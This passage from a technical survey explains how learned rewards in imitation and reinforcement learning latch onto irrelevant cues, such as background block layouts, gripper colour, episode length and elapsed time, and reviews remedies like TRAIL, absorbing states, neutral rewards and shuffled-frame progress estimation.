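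For each task, people steered the arm with a hand-held controller and recorded 100 demonstrations. The demonstrations were fixed, but the discriminator also kept training on new episodes from the agent, so the reward kept changing. The discriminator judged single images of 48 by 48 pixels and did not receive the robot's actions. The true reward, which the imitation methods could not access, was one point for every step at which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode.

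### Why the fault grows as the agent improves

Suppose the cube is in the air in half of the expert's frames but only 5 percent of a beginner's. By the formula for the best possible discriminator, one that uses only whether the cube is in the air should give a lifted cube 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91, and a cube on the table 0.34. The agent earns 2.4 points for a frame with the cube lifted and 0.4 for one with it on the table, so the reward encourages lifting.

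Once the agent lifts the cube as often as the people did, both kinds of frame score 0.5 and earn 0.7 points. The discriminator can then improve only by using some other difference. If it can recognize the demonstrated scenes by their background, it can push the scores of all the agent's frames towards 0, and the agent earns almost nothing whether or not it lifts the cube.

The arm in Reacher could collect more reward by spinning faster, but no action changes where the blocks lay when an episode began. When a learned reward credits a cue the agent can't control, good and bad behaviour end up receiving the same reward, so the agent isn't drawn to any particular wrong behaviour.

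One partial remedy is to keep success out of the agent's data. Żołna and colleagues restart a training episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above the median for that episode for ten steps in a row. Lifted cubes then remain common in the demonstrations and rare in the agent's frames, so they continue to mark the expert. With this rule alone, the agent matched human performance in three tasks on one of the two simulated arms: lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another. A second agent, which had the demonstrations and the true reward, never learned to stack. The true reward gives no points until the stack is complete, while the discriminator gives some guidance along the way. Stopping every episode after a fixed number of steps also worked well if tuned, but no single number suited all the tasks. (Ending episodes early can also distort a reward through its sign,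 which is a separate problem.)

### Two extra blocks

The distractor experiment used the other arm, a simulated Sawyer. The task was to lift a red cube, either alone or beside two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green. The table shows the best reward each method reached in its first 12 hours of training, averaged over the random seeds. With data augmentation, the discriminator trained on randomly distorted copies of the images.

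| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube alone | Baseline with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Red cube alone | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Two extra blocks | Baseline with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

All these values are approximate. TRAIL scored higher with the extra blocks than without them, and irrelevant blocks shouldn't help, so a gap of 25 points probably means little. The much larger gap between 30 and 180 probably is meaningful. The table also reports each method's best score, which would hide a later collapse in performance.

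Simple counting suggests why two more blocks do such damage, even though the position of the red cube alone could also identify a demonstration. Suppose the images show which of 100 squares on the table each block occupies. With one block, 100 random demonstrations cover about 63 of the squares, so a new episode has a good chance of starting like one of them. Three blocks have a million possible arrangements, and the chance that a new episode matches a demonstration falls to about one in 10,000. Almost every demonstration now has its own layout, and a discriminator that has learned the 100 layouts can identify the expert from the first frame. Early stopping cannot help with that, because the discriminator can use the layout to distinguish the agent from the expert long before the agent succeeds at anything.

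To test this explanation, Żołna and colleagues ran a control in which the training episodes began with block positions drawn from the demonstrations. The test episodes still used fresh positions, which kept the scores comparable. The training images still contained the blue and green blocks and were as cluttered as before, but the first frames of an agent's episode now looked like those of a demonstration, so they could not be used to tell who was acting. In the main experiment, the extra objects could have caused trouble either by making the scene harder to interpret or because their arrangement identified whether an episode came from the agent or a demonstration. The control separates these two explanations, and Żołna and colleagues conclude that memorization was a major cause of the problem.

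The control does not rule out other cues, because copying the block positions would not remove a difference in lighting. It is also a poor remedy outside a simulator, because someone would have to place the blocks by hand before every episode. TRAIL was the only method that handled the full variety of starting positions, and with the extra blocks it outperformed the people who had recorded the demonstrations.

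Behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, did about as well with the extra blocks as without them. But *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that ACT, which is also trained by imitation, can rely on irrelevant correlations with distractors.

### Memorized layouts and consistent differences

Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The early-stopped baseline gave the training demonstrations almost the maximum score but the new ones only about 0.25, although people had performed the same task in both. TRAIL's average scores for the two sets were almost identical.

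As a second check, Żołna and colleagues attached two small classifiers to the discriminator's image features without letting them influence those features. One had to distinguish expert from agent using only the first frames. The other had to predict which of two randomly assigned groups a demonstration belonged to, which is possible only from memorized details. Both classifiers did worse on TRAIL's features than on the baseline's. Neither could be expected to fall to 50 percent accuracy, because some of the identifying details, such as the position of the red cube, are also needed for the task.

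The memorized layouts are a borderline case of reward misidentification as Tien and colleagues define it, because a discriminator that scores an unseen demonstration at 0.25 does badly on held-out data. Twenty-five extra recordings were enough to expose this overfitting. New frames from the agent would not have exposed it, because the discriminator correctly scores those low.

A difference that holds across all the demonstrations is harder to detect. In another version of the lifting task, the robot in the demonstrations had a gripper of a different colour from the agent's. Every new demonstration would have the same gripper, so a discriminator that relied on its colour would perfectly classify unseen frames from both the demonstrations and the agent. Standard adversarial imitation made no progress on this task. TRAIL took longer than before but eventually overtook behavioural cloning, which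 the change of appearance did not affect.

To find out how bad such a reward could be, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a perfectly accurate oracle that always gives 1 to an expert frame and 0 to an agent frame. Because every agent frame scored 0, the rewards didn't distinguish the agent's better attempts from its worse ones. With the red cube alone, agents trained on the oracle eventually earned about half as much as TRAIL. With the extra blocks, they averaged less than 5 points out of 200. Agents could learn something in the easier case because the demonstrations, with their rewards of 1, were stored in the agent's memory alongside its own experience, so it could still learn to head for states that resembled them.

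### How TRAIL constrains the discriminator

TRAIL needs two *constraining sets*, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, that contain no behaviour relevant to the task. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of every episode, before the expert or agent has done much. Another is to record frames while a random policy moves the robot in both the expert's and the agent's setting. The two choices worked equally well in the task with the altered gripper, but early frames are easier to get because they require no new recordings and no further access to the expert's robot.

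At each update, the discriminator receives an ordinary batch of expert and agent frames and tries to tell them apart. It also receives a batch from the constraining sets. If it classifies half or more of that second batch correctly, training subtracts the usual objective for those frames:

objective = L(ordinary frames) − λ · L(constraining frames), if accuracy on the constraining frames ≥ 1/2

Here L adds log D for each expert frame to log(1 − D) for each agent frame. λ controls the strength of the reversal, and Żołna and colleagues set it to 1. If the accuracy is below one half, the second term disappears.

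Suppose the discriminator scores one early frame from the expert and one from the agent. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give L = −0.2, while scores of 0.5 for both give L = −1.4. Because of the minus sign, the lower L is the better result, so training pushes the scores together. Without the switch at one half, training would push them past each other, because scores of 0.1 for the expert and 0.9 for the agent give L = −4.6, which is better still. But a discriminator that is consistently wrong distinguishes the expert from the agent as reliably as one that is consistently right. The switch prevents this by keeping the discriminator's accuracy near chance.

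The early frames also appear in the ordinary batch, where training favours separating them. But ten frames are only 5 percent of a 200-step episode, and they make up the whole constraining batch, so the reversal easily outweighs this effect. In the experiment with the extra blocks, TRAIL's accuracy on the first steps was 50 percent, as intended.

A constraint on the first ten frames can improve the other 190 because the blue and green blocks usually remain in view and the same network processes every frame. A feature that encodes the blocks' layout at the start therefore also encodes it later, and penalizing that feature in the early frames discourages the network from computing it at all. A discriminator could still satisfy the constraint by detecting that the arm is in its starting position, giving a neutral score, and going back to using the layout once the arm has moved. The matching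 scores on familiar and unseen demonstrations suggest that this did not happen much.

### Why regularization and augmentation were not enough

Generic regularization penalizes a network for fitting complicated functions. This discourages it from memorizing 100 layouts, but does little to stop it from using a simple, consistent difference such as a gripper of a different colour. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It did slightly better than the standard method but still failed with the extra blocks.

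Another approach left the discriminator's image-processing layers at their random starting values and trained only a small network on top. This did reasonably well with the extra blocks, and when combined with early stopping it beat behavioural cloning, though not TRAIL. Żołna and colleagues suggest that random features make spurious associations harder to identify and exploit. The method works by weakening the discriminator in general, without using information about which features are irrelevant.

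Data augmentation randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated it, and added noise. With several cameras, it also dropped some of them. When the extra blocks were present, neither method worked without augmentation. TRAIL fell from about 180 points to 10, and the baseline fell from 30 to 5. Presumably TRAIL depends on augmentation because the constraint covers only the early frames, so the discriminator can still memorize later ones pixel by pixel. But augmentation alone brought the baseline to only 30, since a brighter, slightly rotated image still shows the same three blocks in the same arrangement.

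### Who decides which frames are irrelevant

TRAIL relies on the designer to identify frames that contain nothing about the task, and that judgement comes from outside the data. Żołna and colleagues accept this and concede that one could contrive cases where the choice is difficult, but they argue that good general choices are easy to find in many situations of interest, including robot manipulation. They used ten early frames in every task, and in the two tasks where they varied the number, anything from one to 20 worked well. Beyond 20, performance gradually declined, as expected once the constraint begins to cover frames in which the robot is doing something useful.

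They also claim that a constraining set that captures only some kinds of irrelevance will always help, which is too strong. If a cue appears only later in the episode, such as an object that enters the picture halfway through, it is absent from a set of early frames, so the constraint does nothing about it. The constraint can also do harm. If the demonstrations begin with the object already in the gripper, the first frames contain relevant information, and the constraint teaches the discriminator to ignore it.

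*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives mixed results. Its method learned a reward by contrasting demonstrations with unlabelled robot recordings. Both sets of data were now fixed, and the agent could not gather new experience while it trained. The unlabelled recordings included successes, so the discriminator saw good behaviour on both sides from the start, which is the situation TRAIL's early stopping is meant to avoid.

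Adding TRAIL's constraint to generic regularization raised the average return from 173 to 224 in one of four manipulation tasks, sliding a block, but lowered it from 232 to 178 in another, stacking a banana. Both differences exceed the spread across the three seeds. The constraint therefore doesn't always help, at least when the agent learns from stored data. Agents trained on the true reward reached 312 on the block task and 300 on the banana task. A different correction, which adjusts the loss for successes hidden among the unlabelled recordings, reached 214 and 257. It beat generic regularization alone in both tasks and worked best overall.

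Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid hand-picking frames. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023), for example, adds a penalty that relies on data from several settings.

### Visual distractors in work from 2025 and 2026

Rewards learned from video still change with features of the scene that are irrelevant to the task. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the camera or the lighting in videos of successful executions but not the behaviour, so an ideal reward would have stayed the same. They tested their own model, DiTaR, and three others: Diffusion Reward and VIPER, which score how well a video fits a learned video model, and ReWiND, which estimates progress. The table gives the size of the change in reward as a percentage, first for simulated and then for real videos.

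| Change to the video | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 24.3 / 4.2 | 42.8 / 32.3 | 44.6 / 10.2 | 59.5 / 60.8 |
| Camera turned by 8 degrees | 28.3 / 4.3 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 40.9 / 16.1 | 55.0 / 30.0 |
| Strong change of lighting | 19.4 / 1.6 | 39.3 / 21.0 | 49.7 / 29.5 | 30.1 / 10.2 |

These tests added no objects, so they do not repeat the block experiment. A large change in reward is not necessarily harmful. If a brighter lamp raised the reward of every behaviour equally, the best policy would stay the same. The change is harmful when it differs between behaviours or is large enough to obscure the differences that matter.

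DiTaR also relies on outside information about what is relevant, but takes it from the task's written instruction. First, a network reconstructs the next part of a video with the instruction as an input, which encourages a small internal code to carry whatever the instruction leaves out, such as the background. Training then freezes this code and removes the instruction, so a second code has to recover from the video what the instruction had supplied. The reward uses only the second code, so it could miss anything relevant that the instruction leaves out.

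In 12 simulated tasks, policies trained with DiTaR succeeded 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for ReWiND, 39.9 percent for VIPER and 13.1 percent for Diffusion Reward. All of these policies also received the true reward for completing the task. Policies trained on that reward alone succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, so adding VIPER or Diffusion Reward lowered success. It is hard to say how much of DiTaR's lead comes from ignoring the scenery, because it also learned from a much more varied collection of videos. An ablation by Li and colleagues is more informative. Success fell to 67.2 percent when they removed the task-relevant code.

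Some researchers have dropped the discriminator. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) reviews discriminators built to ignore differences in appearance between expert and agent, and finds them still prone to unstable training. It instead uses the likelihood of a video under a prediction model as the reward. VIPER works on the same general principle, but its reward changed by 41 to 50 percent in Li and colleagues' simulated tests, so dropping the discriminator does not by itself remove sensitivity to appearance.

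Removing the images does not fully solve the problem. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained a discriminator on numerical features of a table game in which players push a ball with a peg. The discriminator's accuracy during training looked healthy, at 55 to 60 percent, but the agent played badly. When the experimenters probed the discriminator, its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Experts do stay close to the ball, and the designers of the expert policy had rewarded this too, but staying close is not the same as playing well. In the main experiments of *TAD* (2026), the discriminator receives only the positions of the robot's joints. Blocks in the background therefore cannot affect its score, but joint positions also don't directly show whether the robot is holding anything.

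## Episode length and early termination

The cues described so far were all inputs to the reward model, such as the speed of a joint, the colour of a gripper or the layout of some blocks. Episode length can mislead a policy without being an input, because the return adds up the rewards from every step. A slightly positive reward at every step favours long episodes, and a slightly negative one favours short episodes.

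An agent may learn to prolong episodes, or to end them as fast as it can, for two reasons. A reward model may learn from recordings in which the better executions are also longer, or shorter, and credit the length, which is reward misidentification in the usual sense. Alternatively, the formula that turns a network's output into a reward may produce only positive numbers, which favours long episodes, or only negative numbers, which favours short ones, whatever the recordings contain. The results look alike, but better recordings cannot fix the second problem because the formula determines the sign of the reward.

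### Formulas that pay or charge for every step

In adversarial imitation, the agent often receives the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Suppose the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, as it ideally is at the end of training. Each step then earns 0.69, so an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps earns 6.9, while one that idles for 100 steps earns 69. The other common reward, log D, is never positive. With the same discriminator, each step earns −0.69, and the totals become −6.9 and −69. An agent trained on log D therefore has an incentive to end the episode sooner, whether by reaching the goal or by breaking something.

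Both effects depend on the value assigned to the end of an episode. Standard implementations give a terminal state a value of zero, as if the agent stayed there forever and received no reward. Ending the episode therefore leaves an agent worse off if it was receiving a reward of 0.69 per step, and better off if it was receiving −0.69. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

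*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows with a three-state example that a well-trained discriminator does not remove the problem. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 2 back to 1 once before it finishes. The best possible discriminator gives 0.5 to the step from 1 to 2. It gives 2/3 to the step into the goal, which makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the other policy's. It gives 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms, but the conclusion is the same.) With a discount factor of 0.99, so that each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the step back, though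 it earns nothing itself, lets the agent collect the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

Jena and colleagues extend the argument to an agent that copies the expert until just before the goal and then alternates forever between a useless step and a good one. This agent earns more than the expert whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and practitioners normally use values close to 1. At 0.99, the agent gives up one final reward and collects the equivalent of about 50 rewards instead.

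The effect was just as strong when Kostrikov and colleagues gave an agent 600 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching for blocks or pushing them together. The agent failed completely when the reward was −log(1 − D) and terminal states were worth zero.

### Learning what an ending is worth

To correct this, they learn the value of an ending instead of fixing it at zero. They extend each finished episode with an *absorbing state*, which leads only back to itself. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 in all others, and the absorbing state's other inputs are all 0. The discriminator trains on absorbing states as well as ordinary ones. If the demonstrations reach the goal while the agent's episodes run out of time, the absorbing state appears only in the expert's data and receives a high reward. If the agent keeps falling over and the expert never does, the state appears only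 in the agent's data and receives almost no reward.

With a discount factor γ and a reward r in the absorbing state, the discounted rewards after the episode ends total γr/(1 − γ), or 99r at γ = 0.99. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, an agent that finishes after 10 steps still receives 0.69 per step afterwards, the same as one that idles, so neither gains from its episode's length. The full method, which also reuses old experience to learn faster, quickly learned both block tasks.

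Jena and colleagues change the formula instead. Their *neutral* reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D)

which is 0 at D = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. A useless step now costs as much as a good one earns, so looping no longer pays. They prove this for an idealized discriminator that gives +R to every action the expert would take and −R to every other.

The formula is neutral only when the discriminator outputs 0.5, and real discriminators often do not. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined it in an earlier method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They observed that a discriminator easily recognizes an untrained agent, so nearly all the agent's steps earn negative rewards and it learns to end the episode early. At an output of 0.1, the agent loses 2.2 points per step, more than three times what it loses under log D at 0.5. Their own algorithm combines this formula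 with learned rewards for absorbing states.

Jena and colleagues compared the options in five gridworld tasks, using 1,000 demonstrations per task. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only at the goal or the time limit. In the other three, it can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. DistShift has lava beside the route to the goal. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts, 20 for each of three random seeds. The two constant rewards use no demonstrations or reward learning.

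| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing states | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

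A thousand demonstrations barely helped the agent when the reward formula had the wrong sign. When the formula instead penalised each step, the agent solved Empty every time without any demonstrations, because finishing the episode ended the penalties.

The absorbing-state method did worst in GoToDoor, at 26 percent, about what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so the discriminator cannot make what follows the red door worth more than what follows a blue one. Only the reward for the final step can differ, and what follows may be worth 99 times as much. The comparison is limited because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the absorbing-state method, without its reuse of old experience, and because all five tasks require the agent to finish something. They did not test the neutral reward on tasks where the agent has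 to survive, where an early run of negative rewards would do the most harm.

Assigning zero value to what follows the end of an episode still causes errors in recent work. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies policies that learn from a person who stops the robot when it is about to go wrong. In one experiment, each stop ended the episode and the reward derived from the stops was zero throughout. The policy still learned to avoid stops at the expense of the task, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy is to treat a stop as a *truncation*: the episode ends, but the learning algorithm still counts the estimated value of the state that would have followed. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related error in policies that learn to reach goals without a learned reward. Their value estimates were too high because they did not account for the future steps lost when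 a failure ends an episode. The paper proposes a correction for failures and leaves episodes that reach a time limit for future work.

### Tasks that one bit can solve

When a person decides where an episode ends, the ending carries information about the goal. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, warns that this can make a test of such algorithms worthless. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, the agent drives a car up a hill and the episode ends at the top. Any constant positive reward favours balancing the pole, and any constant negative reward favours reaching the top. A reward learning algorithm can therefore solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, and an algorithm whose formula already gives the right sign can solve it without learning anything.

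As evidence, the documentation cites a claim that GAIL, the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon, reached a third of expert performance without seeing a demonstration. The claim comes from an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. They fixed an untrained discriminator at 0.5 for every state and action, which made the reward, −log(1 − D), a constant 0.69 per step. A policy trained on that constant earned about 1,000 points of true reward, roughly a third of the expert's total and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. This was not really imitation learning, because the experiment removed the learning of the reward and kept only its positive sign. The result comes from one environment, but it shows how much of a good score on Hopper can come from early termination alone.

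Absorbing states remove the formula's bias, but according to the imitation library's documentation, the ending of an episode still carries information, which every algorithm can then exploit equally. By default, the library does not allow adversarial or preference-based methods to train on episodes of variable length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from single steps. Variable lengths are also acceptable, according to the documentation, where the ending is trivial and the behaviour is complex, as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

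In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tasks that expose the bias directly. An agent can alternate between two states for up to 10 steps or move to a third state, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of +1, so the agent should stay as long as possible. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives a reward of −1, so it should leave. The researchers ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds and trained the imitation methods on demonstrations from an optimal policy.

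The results of three GAIL implementations depended on the sign of their rewards. Those from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, from a library by Justin Fu, did the opposite. Testing on only one of the tasks would have made GAIL appear to work in one library and fail in another.

A preference learner matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. It compared clips of equal length, which all have the same true return in these tasks, so the comparisons gave it no information about the reward. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and these determined whether the agent stayed in the episode or ended it early.

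This difficulty extends beyond these two tasks. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds nc to the total of an n-step clip. When both clips have n steps, the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so no number of such comparisons can identify it. But when episodes vary in length, c may determine whether the agent finishes or stalls. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy derived from a poorly learned reward could avoid terminal states forever and receive a return of minus infinity. Its evaluation used a discount factor of 0.999 to keep the totals finite.

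Clips of unequal length provide evidence about c, because the difference between their totals includes c(n_B − n_A). But if the preferred clips are usually longer, a positive c is enough to explain many of the labels, and the reward model learns from the data to reward length.

### The Atari policy that does nothing

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, learned rewards for Atari games from 12 recordings per game, ranked by score. The recordings came from partly trained agents, with the score and number of lives hidden. The method samples many reward functions rather than fitting one, drawing each roughly in proportion to its probability given the rankings. Each policy therefore has a distribution of returns across the sampled rewards. The mean serves as the prediction and the 5th percentile as a pessimistic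 estimate, which the policy's return exceeds under 95 percent of the sampled rewards.

When Brown and colleagues tested four partly trained policies, they noticed that higher scores came with longer episodes. A small positive reward at each step would make any long episode look good. To check this, they wrote a policy that never presses a button. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, this policy survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. In Breakout, it never releases the ball. The table compares it with the best of the four partly trained policies.

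| Game | Policy | Mean learned return | Pessimistic estimate | Game score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1,021 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 | 2,265 |
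| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

Dividing the returns by the number of steps shows two different errors. In Beam Rider, an idle step earns about 0.001 and a step of the trained policy about 0.019. The learned reward favoured real play per step, but the idle policy offset this by lasting 34 times as many steps. In Seaquest, an idle step and a trained step both earn about 0.025, so the learned reward did little more than count steps.

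The pessimistic estimate gave a clear warning about the idle policy in Beam Rider, because some of the sampled rewards gave idle frames a slightly negative value and the disagreement grew over nearly 100,000 steps. The warning was weak in Breakout, where the idle policy's estimate of 1.0 was still above the worst trained policy's 0.5. There was no warning in Seaquest, because at least 95 percent of the sampled rewards gave the idle policy a positive return. This kind of uncertainty estimate depends on disagreement among the sampled rewards, so it cannot reveal an error that nearly all of them share.

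A pessimistic estimate can also wrongly flag a good policy. A Breakout policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points but had a pessimistic estimate of −370, far worse than the idle policy's. The best recording had scored only 32, so the rankings provided little evidence about play near 401 points. Two ways to estimate uncertainty that need less computation were no more dependable. Randomly switching off parts of the network gave no warning in Breakout, Seaquest or the racing game Enduro. An ensemble of five reward networks ranked the idle policy last in all five games tested, but it also ranked the weakest trained policy first in Breakout and Seaquest.

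Adding a few recordings helped more. Brown and colleagues added one recording of the successful Breakout policy, ranked above the original 12, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them. The pessimistic estimate became 289.1 for the successful policy and −13.5 for the idle one. In Seaquest, adding one 3,000-step recording of doing nothing lowered the idle policy's mean from 2,472 to −322.

Although these numbers show that the learned rewards were exploitable, policies trained on them beat the best recording in all five games. In Seaquest, these policies lasted about 2,200 steps, so the optimizer never found the policy of leaving the controls alone, which would have lasted 45 times as long and earned far more learned reward. An earlier version of the method did produce a policy with this fault in Beam Rider. The ship darted left and right between two of the enemy's firing lanes, stayed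 alive for a very long time and scored almost nothing.

The preference for longer episodes may come from both a correlation in the recordings and a bias in the method. The method rejected any reward that gave the lowest-ranked recording a negative total, which excludes every reward that is negative at all steps.

### Fixed-length episodes

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step raises or lowers every return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy. The end of the episode also gives no information about the goal. A fallen pole stays on the ground until time runs out, and the learned reward has to score those steps too. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used fixed lengths so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance. Fixed lengths slow training because the agent spends many steps in situations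 it can no longer change.

Brown and colleagues used a learned reward to score human play in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired lasted 938 steps and got a learned return of 83.0. Another, who shot only the aliens in two columns, scored 315 points in the game but lasted 728 steps and got a learned return of 56.2. When they counted only the first 600 steps of each recording, the hiding player's return fell to 32.4, below the other player's 34.6. The three players with the highest game scores now had the three highest learned returns, though the second and third were in the wrong order. The learned reward therefore contained some information about good play, which differences in length had hidden.

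Comparing episodes of equal length does not correct other errors in the reward. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, the learned reward correctly ranked the darting ship last. But it gave 68.1 to a policy that was trained on it and scored 649 points, and only 36.7 to a policy that was trained on the true reward and scored 2,135.

Not every task can have a fixed length. A language model ends its own episode when it produces an end-of-sequence token, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, so the policy controls the length of the answer.

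Even when episodes have a fixed length, a learned reward can track the time within an episode. A reward that depended only on the step number would be useless but harmless, because every episode would earn the same total. But a network that takes images as input has to infer the time from them, and the policy may be able to change what those images show. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the features their reward used seemed to reverse as the game went on, and so acted as a measure of elapsed time. Their pre-training may have encouraged this, since it partly involved predicting the number of steps between two frames. Robot reward models that learn from video could also infer time from images.

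## Video-learned robot rewards that follow elapsed time

Many robot reward models learn from videos labelled by elapsed time. Such a model takes a video of a robot and an instruction such as "open the drawer", and returns a *progress reward*, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the task has advanced. Recordings rarely include progress scores, so researchers give frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration the label t/T. As time passes in the demonstration, the *task state* also advances. The task state is the set of task conditions that hold at a given moment, regardless of how long they took to reach. A network can fit the labels by tracking either elapsed time or the task state, and if it tracks elapsed time, it will also reward a robot that does nothing.

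### Why time became the label

People can easily see whether a drawer is open, but they struggle to say whether a gripper that has just reached the handle has done 30 or 60 percent of the job. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that progress also depends on what the robot did earlier and whether it has since undone any of it. Some researchers have asked people to sketch rough reward curves for recordings, but this takes effort for every recording, whereas elapsed time needs no annotation. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) used time labels to pretrain a model on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human videos, far more than anyone is likely to annotate frame by frame.

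The label also has a theoretical justification. If a robot receives −1 at every step until the task is complete, an expert at frame t has T − t steps to go and a remaining return of −(T − t). Dividing by T and adding 1 gives t/T. The label is therefore a rescaled value function that correctly measures how close this expert is to finishing. It doesn't measure this for a robot that has stopped or dropped something, because that robot may never finish.

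Progress labels based on elapsed time are approximate even in demonstrations. A person who hesitates for two seconds is credited with two seconds' worth of progress, and some operators keep recording after the task is done. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, inspected ten recordings from each of their data sources to find where the task actually ended.

### What can serve as a clock

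The simplest measure of elapsed time is the number of frames the model has received. The label is a fraction of T, which isn't given to the model in advance, but demonstrations of one task often last about equally long, so the frame count predicts the label well. Most of these models use a transformer, a type of network that can also take a *position code* with each frame, a set of numbers that marks the frame's place in the sequence. If every frame has one, the code alone is almost enough to predict the label.

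Even with the counter removed, the images contain other cues to elapsed time. In most demonstrations of opening a drawer, the arm starts from rest, reaches forward, closes its gripper and pulls back, so its posture indicates how much time has passed. A robot that makes the same motions a few centimetres to the side of the handle goes through the same postures without gripping it. Steady, purposeful movement is another cue, since demonstrators rarely stop for long or turn back.

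A model's progress estimates can follow elapsed time even if the model was never trained on time labels. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave a general vision-language model the frames of a robot video in order and asked for the percentage of the task completed at each one. The estimates rose steadily for almost any video. Ma and colleagues suspect that the model learned to rely on chronological order from captioning and answering questions about ordinary videos.

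### Eight seconds in front of a closed drawer

Suppose that demonstrations of opening a drawer last 10 seconds, and that a robot stands still for 8 seconds with the drawer closed. The task state has not changed, so the correct progress score is 0, but a model that depends only on elapsed time returns 0.8. If the reward is the increase in this score, the robot receives a total reward of 0.8 for standing still.

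A robot that works faster than the demonstrators can receive less reward. Suppose another robot opens the drawer in 5 seconds and the episode ends then. The table shows each robot's reward under three ways of converting the clock-reader's score into a reward, with one reading per second and no bonus for success.

| Reward | Stalls for 8 seconds | Opens the drawer in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
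| The score itself, every second | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| The score minus 1, every second | −4.4 | −3.5 |

The third row ranks the two robots correctly, but only because its reward penalizes elapsed time. A robot that broke the handle after 2 seconds, ending the episode, would be penalized only 1.7. This is the termination bias that Jena and colleagues described in adversarial imitation.

Nie and colleagues use a safer conversion, potential-based shaping. They add the discounted increase in the score to the true reward for success, and count the score as zero once the episode has ended. Without discounting, the stalled robot gains 0.8 and then loses it all when the episode ends, so stalling cannot become the best policy. A score that rises with elapsed time can still harm training, because each stalled second adds a small reward that reinforces whatever the robot was doing.

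### Shuffled frames

Ma and colleagues' remedy, *Generative Value Learning* (GVL), removes the frames' time order from the input. They select 30 frames from a video, shuffle them, and ask Gemini 1.5 Pro what percentage of the task is complete in each one. The first frame stays marked as the start, because many robot videos would look just as plausible backwards. GVL uses the model as released, with no further training, and t/T appears only in optional examples in the prompt.

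To measure the result, Ma and colleagues introduced *value-order correlation* (VOC):

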